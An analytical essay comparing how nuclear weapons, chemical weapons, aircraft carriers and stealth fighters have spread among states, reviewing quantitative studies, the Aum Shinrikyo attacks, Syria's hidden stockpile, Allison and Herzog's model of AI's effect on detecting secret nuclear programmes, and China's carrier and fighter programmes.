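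South Africa had some of these advantages. According to *Learning to build the bomb* in Physics Today, in the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory but did not know how to build or run a nuclear programme, and it sought help from Western countries. It later built six bombs, then dismantled them in the early 1990s.

Kroenig's and Kemp's findings are compatible if help saves time but is not necessary. Kroenig's result calls for caution partly because states do not receive sensitive assistance at random. Those that seek it probably want a bomb more than others do, and their determination may explain some of the effect he measured.

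### Jo and Gartzke on who starts a programme and who finishes

Case histories are a poor guide to how much technical capacity matters in general, because they leave out the many states that never tried to build nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke included those states in *The Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). Their data cover 1939 to 1992 and contain 4,697 observations, each of one state in one year. They estimated separately what makes a state likely to have a weapons programme and what makes a programme likely to produce weapons. This roughly matches the distinction between willingness and ability, although technical capacity can affect both.

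The study measured capacity with an index that gives a state credit for each of seven things: uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nitric acid production, electricity, nuclear scientists, and specialists in electronics and explosives. Moving a state from the average score to the maximum raises the estimated probability that it has a programme about fourfold, from 0.046 to 0.188, but a fully capable state still has no programme more than 80 percent of the time. The same move barely changes the chance that an existing programme produces weapons. Threats from other states, the presence of a nuclear-armed patron and a state's standing in the world also affect the outcome.

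Capacity appears to matter surprisingly little in this result once a programme exists, given that the history of the first bombs suggests that making the fissile material takes most of the effort. The index may be flawed. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan (2010) reviewed how political scientists had measured nuclear capability and found that they mostly counted general industry and ignored the plants that make fissile material.

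Some of Jo and Gartzke's indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. A state counts as having nuclear engineers if it has run a research reactor for three years, and as having specialists in explosives and electronics if it assembles cars and makes radios or televisions. Their scores for 2001 rank Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test its first weapon five years later. South Africa also scores below full capability, although it had built six bombs and still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the index measures the bottleneck this badly, its weak link with finished weapons is poor evidence on whether the bottleneck matters.

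Sagan similarly criticizes Jo and Gartzke's conclusion that the spread of technology outweighs the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Jo and Gartzke had no direct measure of how nuclear knowledge spread, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. This measure rises for every state at once and would also reflect anything else that changed over the same period.

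### How many states could build a bomb

The mismeasurement also affects the count of states with nuclear latency, meaning those that have not built a bomb but could make fissile material, and so a bomb, fairly quickly. The political scientist Stephen Meyer used ten indicators to count thirty-four such states in 1982. Richard Stoll extended the data and counted forty-eight for 1992, but he had dropped Meyer's requirement that a state have its own uranium, because he assumed anyone could buy it. Even without that requirement, his list left out North Korea.

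Politicians and campaigners then left out the conditions attached to such numbers. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, cited estimates that forty countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, which he said was worrying if they had the fissile material. Sagan traces how the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability". Greenpeace went further and claimed ElBaradei had admitted that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb in several months.

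A stricter definition gives a much smaller figure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (David Allison and Stephen Herzog, 2025) counts roughly ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle, the chain of steps that produces and processes nuclear material, but have not made weapons. If Kemp is right, however, a state could join this list in secret and without much industry, so the count may understate how many states could build a bomb given a few years. By either count, several states that could build a bomb have not done so.

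The nine states with nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kemp thinks most other capable states are satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they ever need one. Many of them trade with the United States and rely on it for security, and without a serious threat, the disadvantages of a bomb would outweigh its benefits. He also gives some weight to a norm against nuclear weapons, which states have reinforced by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

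Jenkins gives the treaty more credit. When he wrote in 2014, the only states that had not joined or had left were four nuclear-armed states and newly independent South Sudan. He counted nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria had stopped, or agreed to stop, well short of a weapon. That record looks good only without North Korea, which was a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

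Civilian nuclear power has also spread weapons less than one might expect. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which counts both pursuing and acquiring weapons as proliferation, the political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that an energy programme gives a state useful skills. But it also draws the attention of inspectors and foreign intelligence, and gives the state more to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions. These effects offset each other, so states with nuclear power have not been clearly more likely to seek a bomb. A small secret centrifuge plant does not depend on a power industry, so it does not bring these restraints.

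### North Korea and Iran

North Korea had few of the advantages that the indices measure, and it did not keep its programme secret either. In the early 1990s, the IAEA discovered that the country had removed spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and found a discrepancy showing that its declarations were incomplete. The government froze the programme in 1994, restarted it in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew roughly what it was doing for more than a decade, but the inducements they offered did not end the programme permanently, and none of them went to war to stop it.

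North Korea used plutonium for that test, so the low cost of centrifuges does not explain this case. In July 2008, Wood, Glaser and Kemp could cite reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but no enrichment plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea* (2010) noted that in November 2010 the American physicist Siegfried Hecker drew attention to what appeared to be a pilot plant with 2,000 centrifuges, which outsiders had learned of only after it was built. In 2013, researchers told MIT News that the weapons programme was relying less on foreign technology than it once had.

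North Korea's weapons program took a large effort from a poor economy and led to sanctions and deeper isolation. The government exported little and had few allies, so it had less to lose from isolation than South Korea or Sweden would have had. Kemp therefore lists North Korea among the difficult cases for a policy that tries to change a government's motives. Such a policy needs something the government values and outsiders can offer or take away.

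Iran kept its enrichment programme secret for more than fifteen years. Sources outside any government revealed it in August 2002, and six months later Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. Inspectors then found that it had failed to declare earlier experiments. The programme became a source of domestic political support. Jenkins wrote that Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. A 2015 agreement capped its enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in 2018.

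In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. The strikes could wreck known plants, but the loss of inspections made it harder to find out where the enriched uranium was and whether anyone was building centrifuges elsewhere.

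### Whether AI will help hiding or detection more

Inspectors' ability to detect weapons work has long influenced what states attempt. Allison and Herzog borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge, by lawfully building capacity while putting off the decision to make a weapon; hide its work; or sprint openly for a bomb. Hiding becomes more attractive when detection is weak.

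Detection has mostly improved after failures. The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's large secret programme, which used the same magnetic method as Y-12, led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. The exposure of Khan's network prompted closer tracking of trade and shipping. Inspectors still concentrate on fissile material because the last stage, turning it into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories that give off almost no signal.

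Allison and Herzog expect AI to help both those seeking nuclear weapons and those trying to detect them. A language model trained on scientific literature might guide less experienced staff through work that once required specialists, including running an enrichment programme or making parts that export controls would otherwise deny them. Companies improve these models for commercial reasons, so these capabilities grow regardless of demand for nuclear weapons. To aid detection, software can search satellite images for unusual activity, pick out suspicious purchases in trade records and distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Allison and Herzog worry that agencies adopt such tools slowly because of small budgets, disputes over sovereignty and long validation procedures.

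They model this contest with a Relative Advantage Index, which is a proliferator's ability to evade detection minus the world's ability to detect, or RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*). They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. It initially doubles in about three years in the slow case, about two years in the middle case, and seven months in the fast case. *D* rises in either two small steps or three large ones, which they call a moonshot.

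The probability of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*κ*·RAI)),

where *κ* sets how sharply the odds turn. It is 0.4 with ordinary upgrades and 0.6 with the moonshot. Detection is almost certain while *D* is well ahead, and it falls towards 10 percent once *P* is. States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, which corresponds to ten latent states with a yearly chance of 0.5 percent each. Adding up the undetected attempts over ten years gives an expected number *R*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*). In a second version, which they call opportunism, the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once evasion is far ahead.

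| Growth of evasion | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, opportunism | Moonshot, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Middle | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the slow case with ordinary upgrades, evasion overtakes detection after about six and a quarter years, and nearly all the risk comes after that. The moonshot keeps evasion from overtaking detection for the whole decade in the slow case, but delays it only briefly in the fast case. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments in the fast case would then have to restrict the enabling technology or reduce the demand for weapons.

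Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to structure the analysis, not as a prediction, and its dependence on the chosen point values supports that description. The three moonshot steps raise *D* to 82, while *P* can reach 120, so evasion that grows fast enough must win whatever the inspectors do. A reader who thought physical plant limited evasion to 80 would reach the opposite conclusion from the same equations. The points also have no measurable unit. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fast cases, but in the equation above it cuts *R* by only about 6 percent.

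The starting rate is easier to defend because it roughly matches the record of secret programmes that came to light after 1991. But that record leaves out programmes that were never discovered, which a model of undetected programmes needs to include.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already widely used commercially, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. But people who can use a language model cannot necessarily run a research programme, and Kemp's study suggests that Libya lacked the ability to run one. If Kemp is right that basic centrifuge technology has been within reach of nearly all states since the 1980s, then easier access to expertise removes an obstacle that was already small for most of them.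 It would matter most to the few governments that want a bomb and cannot organise the work, and they would still need uranium, a workshop and some confidence that nobody will find the plant.

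## Chemical weapons in the hands of states and of Aum Shinrikyo

A state can make chemical weapons without uranium or plutonium, and ordinary chemical manufacturers already use most of the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, puts the cost of a substantial arsenal, with hundreds of tons of chemical agent, at tens of millions of dollars. It estimates that the cheapest way to make one nuclear bomb a year cost about $200 million, for a state that worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger secret nuclear programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still fail.

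The comparison with the secret nuclear programme is somewhat unfair, because hiding a chemical programme costs money too. The cost of a nuclear programme has also fallen since 1993, if Kemp's figure of $20 million for a small centrifuge plant is roughly right. The two sums also buy very different amounts of destruction, because chemical weapons are much less lethal by weight than nuclear or biological ones. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted whether chemical weapons deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

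### Hiding inside a civilian industry

Chemical weapons production is easier to hide than to carry out on a large scale. Most of the chemicals and equipment have commercial uses, so buying them proves little, and a factory that makes weapons can also make commercial products. Plants that make nuclear weapons material have unusual features that inspectors can recognise once inside, and many give off signs that sensors can detect from far away. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no highly reliable way to detect chemical weapons production from outside the plant. Inspectors who got in and took samples could find traces, but a government that made related commercial products in the same building could try to explain them away. The inspectors' hardest task was knowing which of a country's many plants to visit.

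The number of people a programme employed gives a better idea of the effort than its price does. Biejan Poor Toulabi's 2021 dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, cites United Nations inspectors' estimates that Iraq's chemical programme employed 1,500 to 2,000 people between 1981 and 1991, including 60 specialists with doctorates, about 200 engineers and about 600 equipment operators. They produced some 130,000 munitions, and Iraqi forces used more than 101,000 of them. Iraq's nuclear programme employed several thousand people and never produced a bomb. South Africa's chemical and biological programme was far smaller, with about 160 technical employees at its two main laboratories, few of whom knew about the weapons work. But South Africa wanted poisons for assassination and sabotage, which take much less work than an arsenal for a war.

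### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, tried to make chemical weapons with its own money and without the resources of a state. Estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion, and its members included trained scientists. At its compound near Mount Fuji, it built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the ton. Estimates of the plant's cost range from about $10 million to $30 million, not far below the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate of what an arsenal would cost a state. The plant never reached its intended output. Leaks and other accidents harmed members, but the leaders did not stop.

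The sect worked for years without serious interference, partly because the Japanese authorities were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. In June 1994 it killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local resident. On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near its compound. The sect destroyed most of its stock to avoid discovery. That March, its leaders expected a police raid and had members hurriedly prepare a small new batch and attack the Tokyo underground. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

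Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, examined the difficulties the sect had in making its chemical and biological weapons. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says they interviewed key members at length, including some on death row, and describes the biological programme as a failure. Comparing the two efforts at the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a feel that people acquire only in a laboratory, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow written instructions (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, the biological work depended more heavily on tacit knowledge.

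Danzig's remark applies better to the small batches than to the plant. The sect's chemists could make enough to commit murder, but a factory also needs engineers and operators who can keep it running safely, and Iraq had employed hundreds of them. Aum could not advertise for such people or call in a contractor when something leaked. The secrecy that kept the police away also prevented it from getting most of the help it could have afforded.

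The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the literature, observes that both sides of the argument about terrorism cite the Aum Shinrikyo case. Sceptics point out how little a rich and determined group achieved, while others reply that it did carry out a chemical attack and that the next group may be more competent. The toll of thirteen deaths probably understates the danger, because the sect gave up its stock for fear of the police, not because it could no longer make more. But Aum is only one group, and its case is better evidence of the value of an industrial organisation than of the odds of another attack.

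### Counting the states

In the 1980s American officials began to warn that poor countries were taking up chemical and biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, a "poor man's atomic bomb". In 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney predicted that thirty countries would have chemical weapons by 2000. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) collected data on which states had pursued or possessed each kind of weapon. When Poor Toulabi re-examined their cases, tracing the claims to their original sources where he could, he counted far fewer states.

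| States that had | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

Part of the gap comes from the years covered. Seven of the 31 chemical possessors in Horowitz and Narang's data, including Germany, Japan and Poland, appear only for 1945, a year that Poor Toulabi leaves out. Without those seven, Horowitz and Narang count 24 possessors and Poor Toulabi counts 18. The disagreement over pursuit is more serious, because Poor Toulabi rejects about twenty of the 33 cases as mistakes and adds only three.

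He traces many of the mistakes to a list of suspected states that the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1993. The office had only compiled names from earlier reports, and it warned readers not to treat the list as authoritative. Horowitz and Narang still relied on it mainly or entirely for eight cases of chemical pursuit. They also recorded Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons, although according to one of their two sources, the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have any such capability. The allegation was mainly that the government had let Soviet forces use Soviet chemical weapons. They counted Iraq as a possessor until 2000, although American investigators had concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

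Secrecy on both sides, accuser and accused, makes such errors likely. Few governments admit to a programme, so much of the public information comes from American intelligence agencies, which normally publish their conclusions without the evidence. Journalists and scholars then repeat an allegation until it looks like several independent reports. Allegations are also often vaguely worded. In 1989 the head of the US arms control agency told senators that about twenty states had a chemical industry able to make a significant quantity of agent, but that no more than five or six had stockpiled that much. Later that year a State Department official told a conference that 22 nations had chemical weapons ready for use. Within days, he and his deputy were telling reporters that the same 22 were suspected of having the weapons or being able to have them.

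Estimates for a single country could change just as much. In 2000 American intelligence agencies reported that Iran had made and stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons. In 2003 they downgraded this to "likely" and then to "may have", and from 2004 they no longer mentioned a stockpile.

Secrecy can also make a count too low. Poor Toulabi records a state as inactive when he finds too little evidence of a programme, though he acknowledges that one may have existed. He also found programmes that Horowitz and Narang had missed, such as Canada's pursuit of chemical weapons until 1969 and Israel's biological weapons. His figures are best read as a count of programmes with reasonable public evidence, while Horowitz and Narang's are closer to a count of programmes that somebody has alleged.

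### Do chemical weapons replace nuclear ones?

Horowitz and Narang concluded that the three kinds of weapon generally go together while states are seeking them, and that a state becomes less interested in the other two once it has nuclear weapons. They estimated how having or seeking one kind of weapon changes the chance that a state will start seeking another in a given year. The result is a hazard ratio, where 2 means that the chance doubles and anything below 1 means that it falls. Poor Toulabi ran the same models on his own data. These are the results before either study controls for wealth, alliances, treaties and similar factors:

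| Effect on the yearly chance of starting | Horowitz and Narang's data | Poor Toulabi's data |
|---|---|---|
| Having chemical weapons, on a nuclear programme | 38.2 | 27.7 |
| Seeking chemical weapons, on a nuclear programme | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Seeking nuclear weapons, on a chemical programme | 8.0 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Having nuclear weapons, on a chemical programme | Almost 0 | 2.4 (not significant) |

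The figures in the first row are far above 1 in both datasets, so states with chemical weapons were much more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. If chemical weapons satisfied a government's wish for nuclear ones, the figures would be below 1. The two studies agree on this point, and their results contradict the simplest version of the "poor man's atomic bomb" idea.

Horowitz and Narang's figure in the last row suggests that nuclear weapons remove almost all demand for chemical ones, but Poor Toulabi gives a simpler explanation. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear-armed state already had chemical weapons when it acquired the bomb, so none could start a chemical programme afterwards. The model was therefore bound to produce a figure near zero, whatever those governments wanted. Poor Toulabi also found that the file behind the published statistics left out the programmes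 of seven countries and gave different dates for seven others.

The criticism of the near-zero figure is convincing, but Poor Toulabi goes too far when he calls his own results strong evidence against the thesis. Very few states started programmes, so his estimates are imprecise, and a statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect. He also concludes from hazard ratios close to 1 that national income had no substantive effect. But those ratios measure the effect of one extra dollar of income per person, and a tiny effect per dollar can add up to a large one over several thousand dollars. For chemical weapons, the estimate was not significant in either direction, which leaves the question open.

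Some of the cases in his dissertation do fit the thesis. Iraqi officials said they had wanted biological weapons as a stopgap deterrent because a nuclear weapon would take so long to develop. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it judged its nuclear weapons sufficient to deter an attack. Other cases fit less well. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones, and the Rhodesian programme targeted guerrillas and political opponents, against whom a nuclear weapon would have been useless. Governments evidently wanted these weapons for different reasons.

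### Why a cheap weapon has few holders

Poor Toulabi counts only Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria as still possessing chemical weapons after 2010, with Egypt still seeking them. Many governments that could have had them decided they did not want them, so far fewer states had them than Horowitz's theory would suggest, given that such weapons require little money or reorganisation.

One reason is that the weapons are not very useful against a modern army. Soldiers with masks, protective clothing and enough warning can survive an attack. Wind and terrain also make the effects hard to predict. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, in some battlefield conditions chemical weapons might be no more effective than the same weight of ordinary explosives, even against unprotected people. They can still hamper an enemy by forcing its troops to wear heavy protective gear. But they do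 the most harm to people without protection, as in Iraq's war with Iran, where they caused some 50,000 Iranian casualties, and in Iraq's attacks on its own Kurdish population. A well-equipped military could therefore give them up without losing much, while a government fighting poorly equipped opponents had more reason to keep them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Because so many of the chemicals have peaceful uses, the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon rather than relying on a complete list of forbidden substances. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site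 in another. The OPCW now has 193 members. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes across all members.

The Convention did more to disarm existing holders than to stop new ones. Poor Toulabi finds that no state has started seeking or acquired chemical weapons since the 1980s, before there was a treaty to join. In his statistical test, members were about 90 percent less likely than other states to start a programme, but that may be partly because governments that want chemical weapons are less likely to sign. The evidence on disarmament is better, because the United States, China, India and South Korea all gave up their weapons when they joined. Other holders gave up theirs for different reasons. The outgoing white governments of Rhodesia and South Africa did not want their successors to inherit the weapons,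 Yugoslavia was breaking up, and Libya wanted relief from sanctions.

Stigma is harder to measure. Governments that had these weapons mostly hid or denied them, which suggests that being known to have them was politically damaging. But secrecy also protects a programme from attack and sanctions, so denial alone does not show that a government was ashamed of them.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared a stockpile of 1,300 tonnes. A joint OPCW-UN mission to destroy the arsenal ended in 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons during the civil war. JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Assad's government had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects there were about a hundred more.

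Inspectors could not settle the matter until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 a Syrian official said searchers had found more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin (The Straits Times, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered, Syrian official says*). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the finds confirmed its earlier view that Assad's government had withheld information about the programme's extent (cash.ch, *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. In November Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's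 cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

Syria fits the American warning of 1993 that inspectors would struggle to know where to look. Assad's government handed over a large stockpile but kept enough to go on killing people, and the rest came to light only after the regime changed. The small number of states that have had chemical weapons is therefore less reassuring than it seems. It is far lower than officials once feared, but since 1945 those states have used their chemical weapons much more often than nuclear states have used their nuclear weapons.

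In Ukraine the chemical at issue is tear gas, which police in many countries use legally. The Convention allows this but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so a state can break the ban without having anything that would count as a weapons programme. Swissinfo's *Tear gas used on Ukraine battlefield, chemical weapons agency finds* reported that in November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a type of tear gas, but its team had no mandate to say who was responsible. Two years later a Ukrainian investigation, with the OPCW's help, connected the gas to the Russian military for the first time. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, writes that the investigation concentrated on a single attack in September 2024 and relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

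Ukraine says that more than 14,000 such incidents have occurred since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The laboratory results are good evidence that someone used tear gas in that trench, but the total is much harder to check. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* reports that the Ukrainian military had identified the gas in only 15 of the 323 cases it recorded in one month of 2024, because it lacked the detectors. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* reports that on 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to use its own procedures to identify those responsible.

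## Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft

Only about eight states fly aeroplanes from ships, and only the United States, China and Russia have put a stealth fighter of their own design into service. No treaty bans aircraft carriers or stealth fighters, and the governments that own them like to show them off. Chemical weapons are different, because most governments that could make them have chosen not to have them, and a treaty now supports that choice.

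### What a carrier demands of a navy

The USS Gerald R. Ford, the first ship of the newest American carrier class, cost about $13 billion to build, not counting its aircraft or escort ships. An unfinished carrier is useless, so a government has to commit the whole sum before it gets anything back. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, argues that high fixed costs explain why sea power is more concentrated than land power. A navy may also need more than one carrier. The Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* mentions that the USS Eisenhower spent two years in a Norfolk shipyard, which would have left a navy with only one carrier without any for that time.

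Training the crew is the other difficulty. *China's aircraft carrier Fujian to achieve full combat capability in 2026* (Global Times, 2026), from Chinese state media, describes how China is training the crew of its newest carrier. Pilots first practise in good and bad weather, by day and by night. The carrier and its escorts then learn to deploy as a group, and finally they exercise far from home, where foreign ships and aircraft may interfere. Between the world wars, only Japan, the United States and Britain got large fleet carriers working. *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* argues that technology and outside threats first pushed the Japanese navy to develop carriers, but that changes in its organisation were critical.

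Horowitz judges that adopting carriers takes a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation. According to his chapter on them, summarised in Strategic Studies Quarterly, more navies acquired the ships after 1945 than learned to fight with them. Most naval powers dropped out of the competition, sided with the United States or looked for a way to counter its carriers. Far more states chose submarines and anti-ship missiles than tried to adopt carrier warfare. Some of them probably could have afforded a carrier but saw no need for one because they could threaten an enemy's carriers for much less.

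The number of states operating aircraft carriers has barely changed in recent years. The Atlantic Council's older list of states flying fixed-wing aircraft from ships names seven: Brazil, China, France, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. The Council called Brazil's place tenuous, and Brazil has since retired its carrier. The Independent's *The Fujian* (2025) lists eleven carriers for the United States, three for China, and two each for India, Britain and Italy. Adding India and Britain to the older list and removing Brazil gives eight states, although Russia's only carrier has been out of action for years.

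### China's carriers

China, a rich latecomer to aircraft carriers, took twenty-seven years to go from buying an unfinished Soviet hull to fielding a carrier of its own design. Ukraine had inherited the hull and sold it in 1998. China commissioned it in 2012 as its first carrier, the Liaoning, and based its second, the Shandong, on the same design. The third, the Fujian, was the first that Chinese engineers designed themselves, and it entered service in November 2025.

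The Fujian launches its aircraft with electromagnetic catapults. The only other carrier with them is the American Ford. China's two older carriers have ski-jump ramps, which can launch only lightly loaded fighters and no large support aircraft. China went from ramps to the most advanced launch system without first fielding the steam catapults that the other ten American carriers use.

China will take longer to match the way the US Navy uses its carriers. Two former American naval officers estimate that the Fujian's deck layout may limit it to about 60 percent of the flight operations of a fifty-year-old American carrier, Philenews' *Η Κίνα θέτει σε υπηρεσία το πιο προηγμένο αεροπλανοφόρο της, το Fujian* reports. In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged that the ship was not yet fully operational, according to El Cronista's *Mide 316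 metros y tiene tres catapultas electromagnéticas*.

Nobody can hide a carrier under construction. PortNews' *China could launch first nuclear-powered aircraft carrier in 2027* (2026) reports that CSIS has tracked China's fourth carrier in satellite images. The hull was about 322 metres long in October 2026, and images from May showed two compartments that look like shielded spaces for reactors. The Chinese government has confirmed that it is developing the ship, but not that the ship will be nuclear-powered. Antena 3's *Fotografiile aeriene din portul Dalian pun lumea în alertă* (2026) reports that Collin Koh, a researcher in Singapore, expects the carrier to take five to ten years to enter service.

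Mint's *China's Type 004, the world's largest aircraft carrier, may be nuclear-powered* (2026) cites a 2025 Pentagon report that China aims to have nine carriers by 2035. China commissioned its first three over thirteen years and would need to add six more in about ten, so analysts think it would have to build several at once. If it succeeds, the number of carriers will rise sharply without any new state operating one.

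### Gilli and Gilli on the limits of copying

Horowitz thinks that a weapon's hardware is fairly easy to copy and that the main difficulty lies in the armed forces that must use it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this was true a century ago but no longer is. A state that copies a weapon hopes to save on research and avoid its rival's mistakes. This works only if the state already has most of the skills and industrial facilities the weapon requires and can easily acquire the rival's know-how. Gilli and Gilli argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

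A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Designers shape and coat a stealth aircraft to reflect very little radar, but three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect.

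To copy a weapon, a state needs laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and past experience, which Gilli and Gilli call its "absorptive capacity". States could once get much of this from civilian industry. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. A modern car company could not do the same with a stealth fighter, because much of the equipment and skill required has no commercial use.

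The know-how has also become harder to pass on. Much of it is tacit, and no one person holds more than a small part of it. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a useful description of an entire atomic bomb, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and one defector could explain only a fraction of the aircraft.

### German battleships and Chinese stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three earlier ones, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its navy, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support, so the navy ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed German research on turbines. Germany still caught up within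 a few years.

By 1910–11 German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit. Horowitz argues that Germany also succeeded because Dreadnought made Britain's large older fleet obsolete, while newer naval powers had less to replace.

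China wanted to match the F-22, the stealth fighter the United States put into service in 2005. It had far more help than Germany did. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired engineers who had worked for Western companies, and bought engines and radars to take apart.

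| | Germany and the battleship | China and the stealth fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88 percent, 1890–1916 | 3,092 percent, 1991–2017 |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Access to the rival's know-how | Limited, and often ignored | Very extensive |
| Time to produce its own version | Three to five years | About twenty years |
| Result, in Gilli and Gilli's judgement | Equal or better | Still inferior in 2018 |

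China's J-20, its answer to the F-22, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli argue that its sides and rear are too visible to radar and heat sensors, and that the small extra wings near its nose suggest a poor basic design. The engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion on developing engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet one exploded in a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 engineers reportedly still did not know why.

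China also struggled to copy much older aircraft. Its carrier-based J-15 is a copy of a Russian fighter more than thirty years old. Because the J-15's engines are weak, it could carry only half its fuel or only four missiles when taking off from a ski-jump. The Fujian's catapults should ease that restriction.

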